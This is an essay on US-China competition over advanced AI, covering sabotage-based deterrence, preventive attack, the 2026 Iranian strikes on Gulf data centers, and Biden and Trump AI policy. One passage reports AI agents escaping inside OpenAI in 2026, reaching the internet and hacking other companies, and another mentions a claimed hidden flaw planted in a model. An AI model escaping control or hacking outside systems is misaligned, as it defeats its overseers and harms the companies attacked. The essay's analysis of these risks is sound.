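Since 2025 the trigger has become harder to identify. Hendrycks and Khoja do not count research in which AI only assists people, but that assistance has grown so much that the companies are approaching the trigger gradually, as the critics predicted. A Chinese spy would need to find out how many decisions the human researchers still make, and that number may differ between teams.

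Abecassis would set the threshold for sabotage much earlier, at things outsiders can count, such as factories for advanced chips or large concentrations of computing power. Those are easier to see and destroy. But a government would then be threatening equipment that companies also use to serve ordinary customers, and some of AI's benefits would arrive later.

### A credible threat

A credible threat requires both the means and the will to carry it out, and RAND's researchers doubted that either country had the means. As Mazarr restates their argument, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might also be able to prevent the attack.

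Wildeford and Delaney doubted that China would be willing to carry out the threat. America's 2018 nuclear policy suggested that it might answer a very damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike, and Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than a nuclear strike. Most people also regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data center as an outrage, so the attacker would look like the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues called the threat "unilateral and coercive."

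Hendrycks and Khoja think this misidentifies the aggressor, because a country that seeks total dominance is the one coercing others. They expect opinion to change as officials come to understand superintelligence, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already prepare to spy on and disrupt rivals' technology. Leading AI projects still depend on a few very large data centers and a fragile supply of chips.

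They add that MAIM can work even if the saboteur stays hidden, because the risk of sabotage is enough to deter a project. This is true of the damage itself, but they also want each act of sabotage to warn the rival that worse will follow. A government that mistakes a ruined training run for a software bug gets no such warning, and blaming the wrong country makes escalation more dangerous.

AI's growing skill at hacking has strengthened the lower rungs. By March 2026 Anthropic had found that its model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation-state, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), an anniversary essay on a book that opposes building superintelligence. In August OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating on its own scale, in one of its models, according to Bilge's *Nobody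 Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (2026).

It is less clear that this helps deterrence. The country ahead in AI will usually have the best AI hackers, but the country behind has the most need to threaten sabotage. The leader can also use its models to find and fix its own weaknesses. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which prefers deterrence to racing, warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

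Yudkowsky and colleagues recount that AI agents got loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. This made attackers harder to identify, because a government that finds an intruder in its largest training cluster can no longer assume that a person sent it. Players in RAND's crisis games had faced the same problem a year earlier.

### An effect that lasts

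A company can restart a sabotaged training run, whereas the damage from a nuclear strike is permanent. Abecassis notes that developers watch training closely and save copies as they go, so they can return to the last good one. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he had taken part in, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both sides continued at a slower pace. He had not yet seen a game in which hacking or even missile strikes stopped AI development.

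RAND's researchers also objected that a country threatened with sabotage might as well continue its project, because it would lose roughly as much by giving the project up as by having it sabotaged. This overlooks that a strike could also destroy the country's data centers, which it could keep and use for everything else if it stopped short of superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping superintelligence altogether. A country that insisted on going ahead would have to spend heavily on protection, which would leave less for research. Hardening its project and refusing to talk would also reveal its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja want to gain some years, until governments can agree on something more stable.

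A delay may be enough for that purpose. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney argued that the danger comes from the gap between two countries' AI capabilities, not from how capable either one's AI is. On that view, stealing a model is also a form of sabotage, because it closes the gap. The best Chinese models are only months behind, so a six-month delay could erase America's lead. Delaney points out that China might not have to damage anything. If it claimed to have planted a hidden flaw in an American model, the Pentagon might be afraid to use that model for anything important.

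The growing number of sites makes lasting damage harder. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023, and in November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked sites in Wisconsin and Georgia to work on the same training run. An attacker would have to disable more places, and the company could shift work to the ones that survived. But the sites are still huge and easy to find, unlike the hidden, scattered project that critics imagine, and the cables between them are a new target. Hendrycks and colleagues expected AI inspectors to help once development became less centralized. Arnold objects that these inspectors don't exist yet and may arrive too late.

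### A way to stop

A country can comply with nuclear deterrence by doing nothing, but under MAIM it has to keep holding back from something valuable and convince a suspicious rival that it is doing so. The paper proposes inspections, which a government would obtain by threatening sabotage. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to attack a rival for crossing a line unless it can detect the crossing, and it needs the inspections to do that. The way around this would be to threaten something else, such as targets unrelated to AI, which he considers close to blackmail.

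Politics could also prevent a government from stopping. Wildeford and Delaney expect opponents to portray any American concession as weakness. In their alternative, America would promise massive retaliation for sabotage, protect its data centers and hide its progress. They call this risky, but it would keep an American victory possible, and they are not sure it is more dangerous than MAIM without clear rules. Delaney adds, more hopefully, that if China feared superintelligence enough to attack American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own projects, which would make it easier for Washington to slow down.

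Arnold describes how fear could instead push each side to attack first, reasoning that the other will attack if it thinks superintelligence is close. Hendrycks and Khoja believe inspections and an agreed escalation ladder would calm this fear. They add that wary rivals will never accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop cheating, and they see deterrence as the way to make that possible.

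Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. The superpowers were safe because neither could disarm the other, whereas MAIM works only if each side remains able to cripple the other's AI. He wants the two countries to formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and the United States to disperse, conceal and protect its data centers. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also published by RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want a more resilient AI industry, as well as defenses against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy is neither to win the race nor to slow it.

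An American government could not fully follow both sets of advice, because one requires it to protect the data centers that the other would leave exposed. The choice depends largely on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps, spread unevenly across fields. If he is right, no single moment would justify a strike, but MAIM would also be less necessary. If AI research suddenly accelerates, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, a well-protected American project is what would frighten China most.

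*Superintelligence Strategy* contains the same conflict. Nonproliferation requires AI companies to keep their models from terrorists, but deterrence only works if foreign spies can still get in. Delaney suggests that a government that favored MAIM should therefore not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity, which is meant to keep out even the most capable states. A company could in principle stop criminals without stopping China. But criminals with access to a model like Mythos could attack with some of a state's skill, and security strong enough to stop them would also stop more of the spies.

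## 2025–2026: Whether a bid for AGI dominance would provoke a preventive attack

Deterrence by sabotage works only if a government is willing to attack a rival's AI project. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judged a war over AGI unlikely but concluded that leaders become more willing to attack the more they expect from AGI. American advocates of a race have spent years raising those expectations.

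### Why attack a country that has not threatened you

If China's leaders expected that in two years the United States would have AI that could disarm China, they would prefer any war to start now, while China's missiles can still deter an invasion.

The United States could promise not to use its new strength. Both countries would gain if China believed this, because a war would hurt both. But once the United States had that strength, nobody could punish it for breaking the promise, so China has little reason to trust it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Robert Powell showed in 2006 that it can lead to war even when each side knows the other's strength and aims exactly. Better intelligence and franker talks therefore may not solve it.

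Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why AGI makes such promises especially hard to believe. A penalty that looks enormous today might not deter a country from breaking its promise once AI had made its economy many times larger. A president who sincerely promises restraint can't bind the next one. Officials in Beijing may also expect anyone who comes close to absolute power to want to use it.

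### A rule for when an attack pays

This reasoning reduces to a simple rule. An attack pays if

*q* × *s* × *L* > *C*

Here *q* is the attacker's estimate of the chance that the rival will gain dominance if it isn't attacked, and *s* is the chance that an attack would stop the rival or delay it for a long time. *L* is the attacker's loss if the rival gains dominance, and *C* is its loss from retaliation. The table uses illustrative numbers, with *L* at 100 and *C* at 20.

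| Believed chance of dominance (*q*) | Chance the attack works (*s*) | *q* × *s* × *L* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 6 | No attack |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 12 | No attack |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 24 | Attack, narrowly |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 48 | Attack |

With these numbers, whether to attack depends on how likely a leader thinks the rival is to gain dominance through AGI. A leader who puts the chance at 20 percent should hold back even with the better attack plan, while one who puts it at 80 percent should attack even with the worse one. Players in RAND's Two Moonshots game split in much the same way.

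*C* can be read as the risk that an attack starts a nuclear war. If that war would be as bad for the attacker as domination, a *C* of 20 means a one-in-five chance. In the last row of the table, the attacker would accept a chance of up to 48 percent. An attacker certain of nuclear retaliation would never strike, because *C* would be 100 and the other side of the formula can't exceed 100.

The rule overstates the value of attacking because it counts a long delay as a full success. It also compares attacking only with doing nothing, but a government that fears falling behind could instead steal the rival's model or build more data centers.

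### What RAND's study found

Burdette and Demelash asked what would happen to international stability if AI kept advancing quickly toward AGI. They identified the variables that push leaders toward preventive war and applied them to three scenarios. Their working paper is dated May 2, 2025, and RAND published the study later that year as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

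Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes the four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). Three are close to the terms of the rule: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, and what it would cost. The fourth is whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is coming anyway, or that the rival will make intolerable demands once it is stronger. This affects *L*, because a rival that grows strong but leaves others alone does them little harm.

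According to the study, the danger of a preventive attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. If armies and companies adopt AGI slowly, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low, but that a country is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The rule suggests this is because a country that already has AGI has seen what it can do, so it is surer of what it would lose if a rival got it too. Its AI may also have improved its weapons and defenses, which would make an attack more likely to work and retaliation less damaging.

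This finding is a problem for hawks who think winning the race would end the danger. The United States could win with China only a few months behind, then face pressure to attack before China caught up. In its 2026 framework, CNAS treats being close to AGI and being its sole owner as separate phases, but warns that they could be hard to distinguish if nobody can tell when AGI has arrived.

Other researchers are more worried. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of published views on the risk of preventive conflict, and put at the low end an article by Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and L. Hoak on why AI "probably won't" cause the next big war. These views differ partly because the writers count different things. Delaney's rough estimates imply a 42 percent chance that China would try to sabotage an American bid for superintelligence, but sabotage includes hacking,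 which a government can do without starting a war.

Uncertainty about AGI could make leaders more or less willing to launch a preventive attack. Leaders who can't tell what AGI would do may fear the worst, but they may also hesitate to risk a war over a vague and possibly distant danger. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* (the Spanish title of a paper on preventive action against AI programs) draws this argument from the history of nuclear proliferation.

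### Osirak, China's bomb and Stuxnet

No country is known to have attacked another to stop it from building AGI. The nearest precedents are attacks on nuclear programs, in which *s* and *C* have varied considerably.

On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it started operating. Israel faced few consequences. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was busy fighting Iran, all the Israeli planes returned, and the UN Security Council condemned the raid without imposing sanctions. It is less clear whether the raid worked. Iraq lost the reactor but then expanded its nuclear program and hid it. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a large uranium enrichment effort that foreign intelligence agencies had mostly missed.

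American officials considered a similar attack on China in 1963 and 1964. President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping the Chinese bomb, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. A State Department study then concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack, which means that *L* in the rule was too small.

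The officials also knew too little to be confident that an attack would work. In August 1964, American intelligence agencies expected no Chinese test before the end of the year, and their analysts thought the first bomb would use plutonium. China tested a uranium bomb that October, so an attack on the plants that most worried American officials might have missed the one that supplied the bomb's uranium.

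In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than attack its nuclear sites without provocation. They added that if the United States were at war with China for another reason, they would closely consider striking those sites.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them within months and kept enriching uranium. But neither government admitted responsibility, and Iran did not go to war. Even a weak attack can make sense when retaliation is likely to be mild. With *q* at 0.8 and *s* at 0.1, the attack is worth 8, which would justify a deniable operation if the harm to the attacker were 5, but not an open war if the harm were 20.

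None of these targets belonged to a country with nuclear weapons, so an open attack on China or the United States would be far riskier than Israel's raid was. Of these precedents, covert sabotage applies most easily to a nuclear-armed country, but it achieved the least.

### Drones over the Gulf's data centers

The 2026 war with Iran gave the first real evidence of what happens when armed forces attack large commercial data centers. On March 1, after American and Israeli forces killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A strike nearby damaged a third site, in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes the strikes on the two Emirates sites as highly likely to have been deliberate.

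Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power, according to Fortune (2026). Its cloud region in the Emirates had three zones, so that if one failed the others could take over. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the attack knocked out two of the three. Amazon counted around 60 disrupted cloud services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*.

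The damage lasted much longer than damage from a sabotaged training run would. In September, Amazon announced that it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of the Emirati zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that Amazon gave no date for recovery and that the Emirates were considering underground data centers.

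A few drones therefore put large facilities out of action for at least six months, about as long as America's lead over China by some estimates. This makes *s* look high for a single site. It is lower for a whole AI project, because a company with several large data centers could move its work from one to another, as Amazon told its customers to do. Moving a frontier training run would be harder than moving a bank's website, since it needs tens of thousands of working chips, which are scarce.

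Distance also protects American data centers, because Shahed drones can't cross the Pacific. China would need long-range missiles, which Washington might mistake for a nuclear attack, or drones launched from inside the United States. Ukraine showed that the second method can work in June 2025, when it hit Russian bombers at their bases with drones it had smuggled into the country on trucks.

Iran's strikes on data centers are weak evidence about whether fear of AGI would lead a country to attack. RUSI suggests other motives, such as scaring investors away from the Gulf, disrupting daily life and warning companies that support the American military. Iran was already at war, so the strikes added little to the retaliation it could expect.

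The same would be true of China and the United States if they were already fighting over Taiwan. If adding AI data centers to the target list raised the cost of such a war by only 3, even the weakest case in the table, worth 6, would favor an attack. Johnson's advisers reasoned this way about China's nuclear sites in 1964. An AGI project may therefore be in more danger from a war that starts over something else than from a surprise attack in peacetime.

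### What the risk means for an American crash program

Critics of racing see this as a reason not to start an open national program. Announcing one would signal to Beijing that Washington expected AGI to be decisive and meant to get it first, which would raise China's estimate of *q*. Gathering the work at one site would also raise *s*.

A government project might also lose some legal protection. RUSI notes that a data center run by the military is a lawful target in war, while one that a company runs for civilian customers is not. When soldiers and civilians share a data center, an attacker has to weigh the military gain against the harm to civilians. China would therefore find it easier to justify bombing a Pentagon AGI complex than a company's cloud data centers.

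Sceptics think an attack is unlikely whatever form the program takes. James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI. If he is right, *q* should be low. *C* is high because any country that bombed American data centers would be attacking a nuclear power.

This reassurance has limits, as Karl Mueller's chapter in the same collection shows, because leaders act on what they believe. Even a technically impossible first strike could provoke an attack if a rival feared it enough. Fearon's argument would protect America only if officials in Beijing accepted it, and a president who asked Congress for a crash program on the grounds that AGI would be decisive would give them a reason to reject it.

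Clark sees a similar dilemma for people who brief governments about AI. Telling officials how powerful AGI might become helps them prepare, but it also gives them the belief that makes an attack most likely. He doubts that informing them anyway, the obvious answer, fully resolves it.

A hawk can accept that a crash program raises the risk of a preventive attack and still support the program. If a peacetime attack is very unlikely, doubling its probability may be acceptable to stay ahead of China. This argument is reasonable while leaders on both sides doubt that AGI is close or decisive. It weakens as AI improves and those doubts fade, and the program's own success would remove them fastest.

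### Secrecy, dispersal and reassurance

Secrecy can protect a project from attack, but a project of this size would be hard to hide for long. If China discovered a secret American program halfway through, it might be more alarmed than if it had known from the start.

Dispersal has fewer drawbacks. Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading data centers out, hardening them and building spares, so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. The spares need to be far apart. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* reports that Amazon's backups failed when the attack damaged several sites in one region. Like any protective measure, dispersal would reassure the United States more than China.

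America could also raise *C* by threatening to retaliate. Mueller observes that such a threat works best against an open attack, because the victim of a covert attack may never be sure whom to punish.

Reassurance addresses China's fear of what a dominant America would do, and Patell and Guest think it need not remove that fear completely. China may doubt that dominance is possible, that America is on course for it, or that America would use it to destroy other governments. In the last row of the table, where an attack is worth 48, China should not attack if it thinks the chance that a dominant America would turn against it is below about 42 percent. In their own model, Patell and Guest assume the rival is certain that America will become dominant and that an attack would prevent this, which lowers the threshold to 20 percent with the same numbers.

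The United States could not prove its peaceful intentions by spending money, because an aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack and would pay just as willingly. A public promise would work better, since breaking it would damage America's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States.

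The United States could instead put valuable assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word. In Patell and Guest's model, the penalty must at least equal the gain an aggressive government would expect from dominance. It is possible that no country has enough assets to pledge.

Their most ambitious idea is to build AI systems that would refuse to help America overthrow other governments, whoever gave the order. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. China would also have to verify that the refusal was genuine, that nobody had trained it away afterward, and that America had no secret model that lacked it. Making the refusal impossible to change would also be dangerous, because correcting a model's goals is one of the main ways to fix it when it goes wrong.

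Diplomatic promises are easy to make but prove little, since an aggressive government would make the same ones as a peaceful government. Patell and Guest still see a use for regular talks, because China's doubts concern future presidents as well as the current one. Each new administration could repeat the promises, and American officials could find out whether China believed them before China decided to attack.

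## 2024–2026: Two administrations make leadership in AI official policy

Joe Biden and Donald Trump both made American leadership in AI official policy, in documents that agencies have to carry out, and both justified it largely by competition with China. Neither ordered the government to build AGI, and they meant different things by leadership. Biden's officials wanted to keep the best chips away from China and get the best models into American agencies faster. Trump's officials also wanted to sell American AI to as much of the world as possible, and by December 2025 that included selling advanced chips to China.

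### Biden's memorandum

On October 24, 2024, a month before the congressional commission proposed its Manhattan Project, Biden signed the country's first national security memorandum on AI. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) directed agencies to keep America ahead in developing "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", to use powerful AI for national security, and to help shape international rules. Biden warned that if the government moved too slowly, it risked "losing ground to strategic competitors". Brainard (2024), in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*, specified that the lead that mattered was in "the most advanced AI models".

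Biden concentrated on what AI development depends on, such as visas for foreign experts, advanced chips, and faster permits for data centers and power lines. He set no deadline or required level of ability for American AI. He also addressed theft and sabotage, giving agencies 180 days to list the most likely ways foreign governments could disrupt or compromise the AI supply chain. In CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, the analyst Hanna Dohmen wrote that part of the motive was to stop rivals like China from using AI to undermine American competitiveness.

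The memorandum gave the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute 180 days to seek tests of at least two leading models before their release. Testers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the development of other dangerous models. The last two checks come close to testing for loss of control and for an intelligence explosion. The National Security Agency would run classified tests of hacking ability. The Energy Department would test for nuclear risks and finish its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model.

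Biden's memorandum gave nobody the power to delay a model's release. Companies could refuse to take part in the institute's testing. If the institute found that a model could seriously harm the public, it was to inform the developer and recommend a remedy.

His firm limits applied to the government's own use of AI. A companion White House framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, from letting AI make the final decision on an asylum claim, and from taking humans out of the steps that inform and carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Agencies could use some other risky systems, including malicious software that might rewrite its own code or spread without human oversight, if they first assessed and tested them. An agency's chief AI officer could waive those safeguards, but not the prohibitions, for a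 year at a time to avoid "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

Biden had less than three months left in office. The American Institute of Physics pointed out that most of the memorandum's deadlines would fall after he left, which left much of the work to his successor's discretion. Trump rescinded the 2023 executive order that had called for the memorandum. His Commerce Department kept the testing institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety".

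### What Sullivan and Buchanan wanted a lead for

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the memorandum to officers at the National Defense University. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) said that some experts had told him AI's abilities would grow exponentially within the decade, while others expected progress to slow, so that applying existing AI would matter most. He considered it his job to prepare for both. This helps explain why the memorandum is broader than a Manhattan Project for AGI, which would make sense only if the first group was right.

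He argued for speed mostly in using AI, as Kahl and Mitre did a year later. He feared that America could have "the best team but lose because we didn't put it on the field". Rivals might use AI to erode advantages in space and under the sea that had taken decades to build, and he doubted that they would observe the same principles as the United States.

Sullivan denied that safety would slow the country down. He said that early railroads ran faster once they had safety standards, and that soldiers and spies would likewise adopt AI sooner if they trusted it. This is a good argument for testing a system before an agency relies on it, but it is weaker when a company is deciding whether to train or release a more powerful model, because the company can lose its lead by testing for longer.

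At the end of his term he sounded more worried. On January 13, 2025, a reporter asked him to name the greatest threat facing the next administration. He named the speed at which AI would transform the world, rather than China or Russia, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025). Days later, in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he warned of lethal weapons becoming available to many people, mass job disruption and "an avalanche of misinformation". He said he was not "an AI doomer", and he urged Trump to work with Xi Jinping on a global framework.

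Axios also reported, based on background conversations with Biden's senior officials, that they cared about ethics and jobs but calculated every move to keep China from getting to advanced AI first. This is a journalist's summary of anonymous remarks, so it is weak evidence on its own. But it fits the administration's actions, since its strongest measures were restrictions on chips and its testing was voluntary.

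Sullivan has since recalled in Asialink that the single sentence on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi endorsed in Lima took more than a year to negotiate. He thought limits on AI would be even harder to agree on, partly because several competing companies would have to take part in the talks.

Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, had pushed for chip controls since 2021. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he said the controls never depended on a belief in AGI. Officials had justified them by what the chips could already be used for, for example designing nuclear weapons and breaking codes. He had wanted Sullivan to go further, and regretted that the administration had not acted sooner against exports of chip-making machines and high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need.

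Buchanan thought a lead in computing power could at most buy time, and that a country that failed to use the time would get "zero points". Like Sullivan, he feared that rivals would put AI to military use faster, as Germany had done with the tank, which Britain and France invented. He said he would never advise a nation to "bank its entire future on superintelligence", but would not advise one to give up preeminence in AI either.

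In March 2025, Ezra Klein of the New York Times pressed Buchanan on what Washington should have done with the time, in an interview published as *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. Buchanan said that Biden's team had been "building a foundation" for something that would arrive after the team left office. Klein was frustrated by policy conversations that begin with the claim that the most transformative technology in history will arrive within two or three years, then turn vague when he asks what to do about it.

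The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, thinks both administrations were in effect racing. In *The AGI Mythology*, it calls the government the "chief enabler" of American companies' race to AGI. The charge is fair in that companies trying to build AGI gain from faster permits and a weaker Chinese competitor, whatever the government's official reasons, but it does not show that the government itself put AGI ahead of its other goals.

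### Vance and the Action Plan

Vice President JD Vance set the new administration's tone in February 2025, when he told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. That May, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could call a pause if AI became dangerous. Vance said he did not know, and that if America paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

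Vance put this as a question and gave no evidence about what China would do. Like other hawks' replies that year, his argument counts against the United States stopping alone but not against a pause that both countries could verify.

The administration published its full policy on July 23, 2025, under the title "Winning the Race". The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by Trump that the country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, Ford (2025) summarized the plan's aim as AI supremacy in a race with China.

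The recommendations under that heading concern several different races. In the passage closest to a race for AGI, the White House called for "the most powerful AI systems in the world", but in the same sentence it also called for America to lead in applying them. It identified slow adoption, especially in large organizations, as the main obstacle to benefiting from AI, and proposed a "try-first" culture in American industry. It left private companies to build frontier models and mainly promised to remove regulations that stood in their way.

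Abroad, the Trump administration sought market share for American AI. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, called winning "non-negotiable" in the White House announcement (2025) and wanted the world to keep running on American technology. The law firm Davis Polk, in its paper *America's AI Action Plan*, likewise read the international part of the administration's plan as a bid for primacy in the AI market, combined with stronger export controls. CNAS saw a clear break between Biden, who had relied on restricting chips, and Trump, who promoted American AI overseas.

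The plan is less dismissive of safety than Vance's Paris speech. It acknowledges that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a given answer, and it directs the Pentagon's research agency to start a program on understanding and controlling AI systems, citing the difficulty of using unpredictable AI in defense, where lives are at stake. The officials also wanted to evaluate American models for national security risks because those models were "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries would soon have (quoted in MeriTalk). Spy agencies would collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects.

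The White House's commercial goal of making American open-weight models a worldwide standard conflicted with this caution, because the models would also be available to the Chinese military. Encouraging open-weight models makes sense if influence comes from having many users, but much less sense if the aim is to keep the most powerful AI from a rival.

### The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), an order that calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", a comparison that had appeared in the congressional commission's report a year earlier. The order describes America as "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI but does not mention AGI.

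The Genesis Mission aims to speed up science. The Energy Department would connect its supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data in one platform, use the data to train models for particular sciences, and build AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. Within 60 days the department had to propose at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. Within 270 days it had to try to show the platform working on at least one of them. *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that officials also compared the effort to Apollo, and that the department's stated aim was to double the productivity and impact of American research.

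Unlike the Manhattan Project, which had its own money, secret sites and a single product, Genesis would succeed through many discoveries by many laboratories. The order repeatedly makes the work depend on "available appropriations", money that Congress has yet to grant. It also calls on officials to look for opportunities to collaborate with scientists abroad. Automated research could still bring AGI closer as a side effect, particularly since semiconductors are on the list of fields.

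The comparison could alarm Beijing, as the commission's proposal could, although the order itself describes a program for scientists.

### The Pentagon is told to hurry, and to think about AGI

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, issued an AI strategy in January 2026 that was more urgent than anything from the White House. He wanted an "AI-first" fighting force and ordered seven "pace-setting projects", including drone swarms, AI agents for planning battles, and chatbots for the department's three million staff. The armed forces were to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and a new board could waive internal rules that got in the way.

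Hegseth came close to defining racing when he wrote in his strategy that the department had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But he meant a race to put AI into use, and none of the seven projects was to build AGI. Under such a policy, soldiers could come to depend on a system that does not carry out orders as intended. Katzke and Futerman described a different danger, in which a laboratory rushes to build a system nobody can stop, although a military full of poorly aligned agents would give such a system more to exploit.

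Hegseth also wanted contracts that allowed the military "any lawful use" of a company's models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 the Pentagon moved to cut the company off as a supply chain risk. The Pentagon wanted the best models as quickly as possible, but it evidently also cared about controlling how it used AI, since it was willing to lose access to the models of one of the country's leading developers.

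Congress was the only branch to write AGI into a defense law. Section 1535 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. Congress told the committee to do the following:

- Draft policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any in existence, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI.
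- Study which technologies might lead to AGI, and how soon.
- Assess what rivals are doing and how the United States could defend itself against their advanced AI.
- Plan how the Pentagon would oversee such systems, including how people could override them.

Congress set deadlines of April 1, 2026, for creating the committee and January 31, 2027, for its report, so lawmakers are still waiting for the report. Congress mandated preparation for AGI regardless of who builds it, but did not call for building it first or provide money for a crash program. This mandate is closer to what Jim Mitre had asked the Senate for in March 2025 than to what the congressional commission recommended.

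The intelligence agencies' public threat assessments are also more restrained than talk of a race. In 2024 they described Chinese companies as world leaders in voice and image recognition and in mass surveillance. In March 2025 they judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, which a country could do by exporting good, cheap models. They also expected the Chinese military to use language models to spread fake news, imitate people and support cyberattacks. These are serious concerns, but the agencies did not say publicly that China had a crash program to build AGI. They may know more than they publish, though officials who wanted support for an American program would have had a strong reason to declassify evidence of a Chinese one.

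### Selling chips to the rival

In its Action Plan, the White House described denying adversaries advanced computing power as a matter of both "geostrategic competition and national security" (quoted in WorldECR, a trade publication on export controls, 2025). The administration agreed the same month the plan came out to let Nvidia resume selling China a chip it had blocked in April.

| Date | Decision |
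|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden bars the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | Biden extends the ban to weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with it |
| January 2025 | Biden proposes limits on chip sales to most of the world |
| April 2025 | Trump blocks the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for China under the 2023 rules |
| May 2025 | Trump drops Biden's worldwide limits |
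| July–August 2025 | Trump allows the H20 again and takes 15 percent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump approves the much stronger H200 for approved Chinese buyers, with 25 percent for the government |

The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips, which Trump continued to withhold, but it was better than anything China could make in quantity. Sullivan had wanted "as large a lead as possible" in such technologies, protected by strict controls on a few critical items, an approach he called a small yard with a high fence. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes the policy as the "Sullivan doctrine". Sullivan told the New York Times that the H200 decision was "nuts" and that America was "literally handing away our advantage". He later admitted that his team had never planned for a successor who would loosen the controls. Like many in Washington,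 he had assumed that a president tougher on China in general would be tougher on chips.

The dispute also divided people who wanted America to win, some of whom saw selling chips to China as a way to do so. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued that if Nvidia stayed out of China, Huawei would take the whole market, use the profits to improve its chips and then sell them around the world. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

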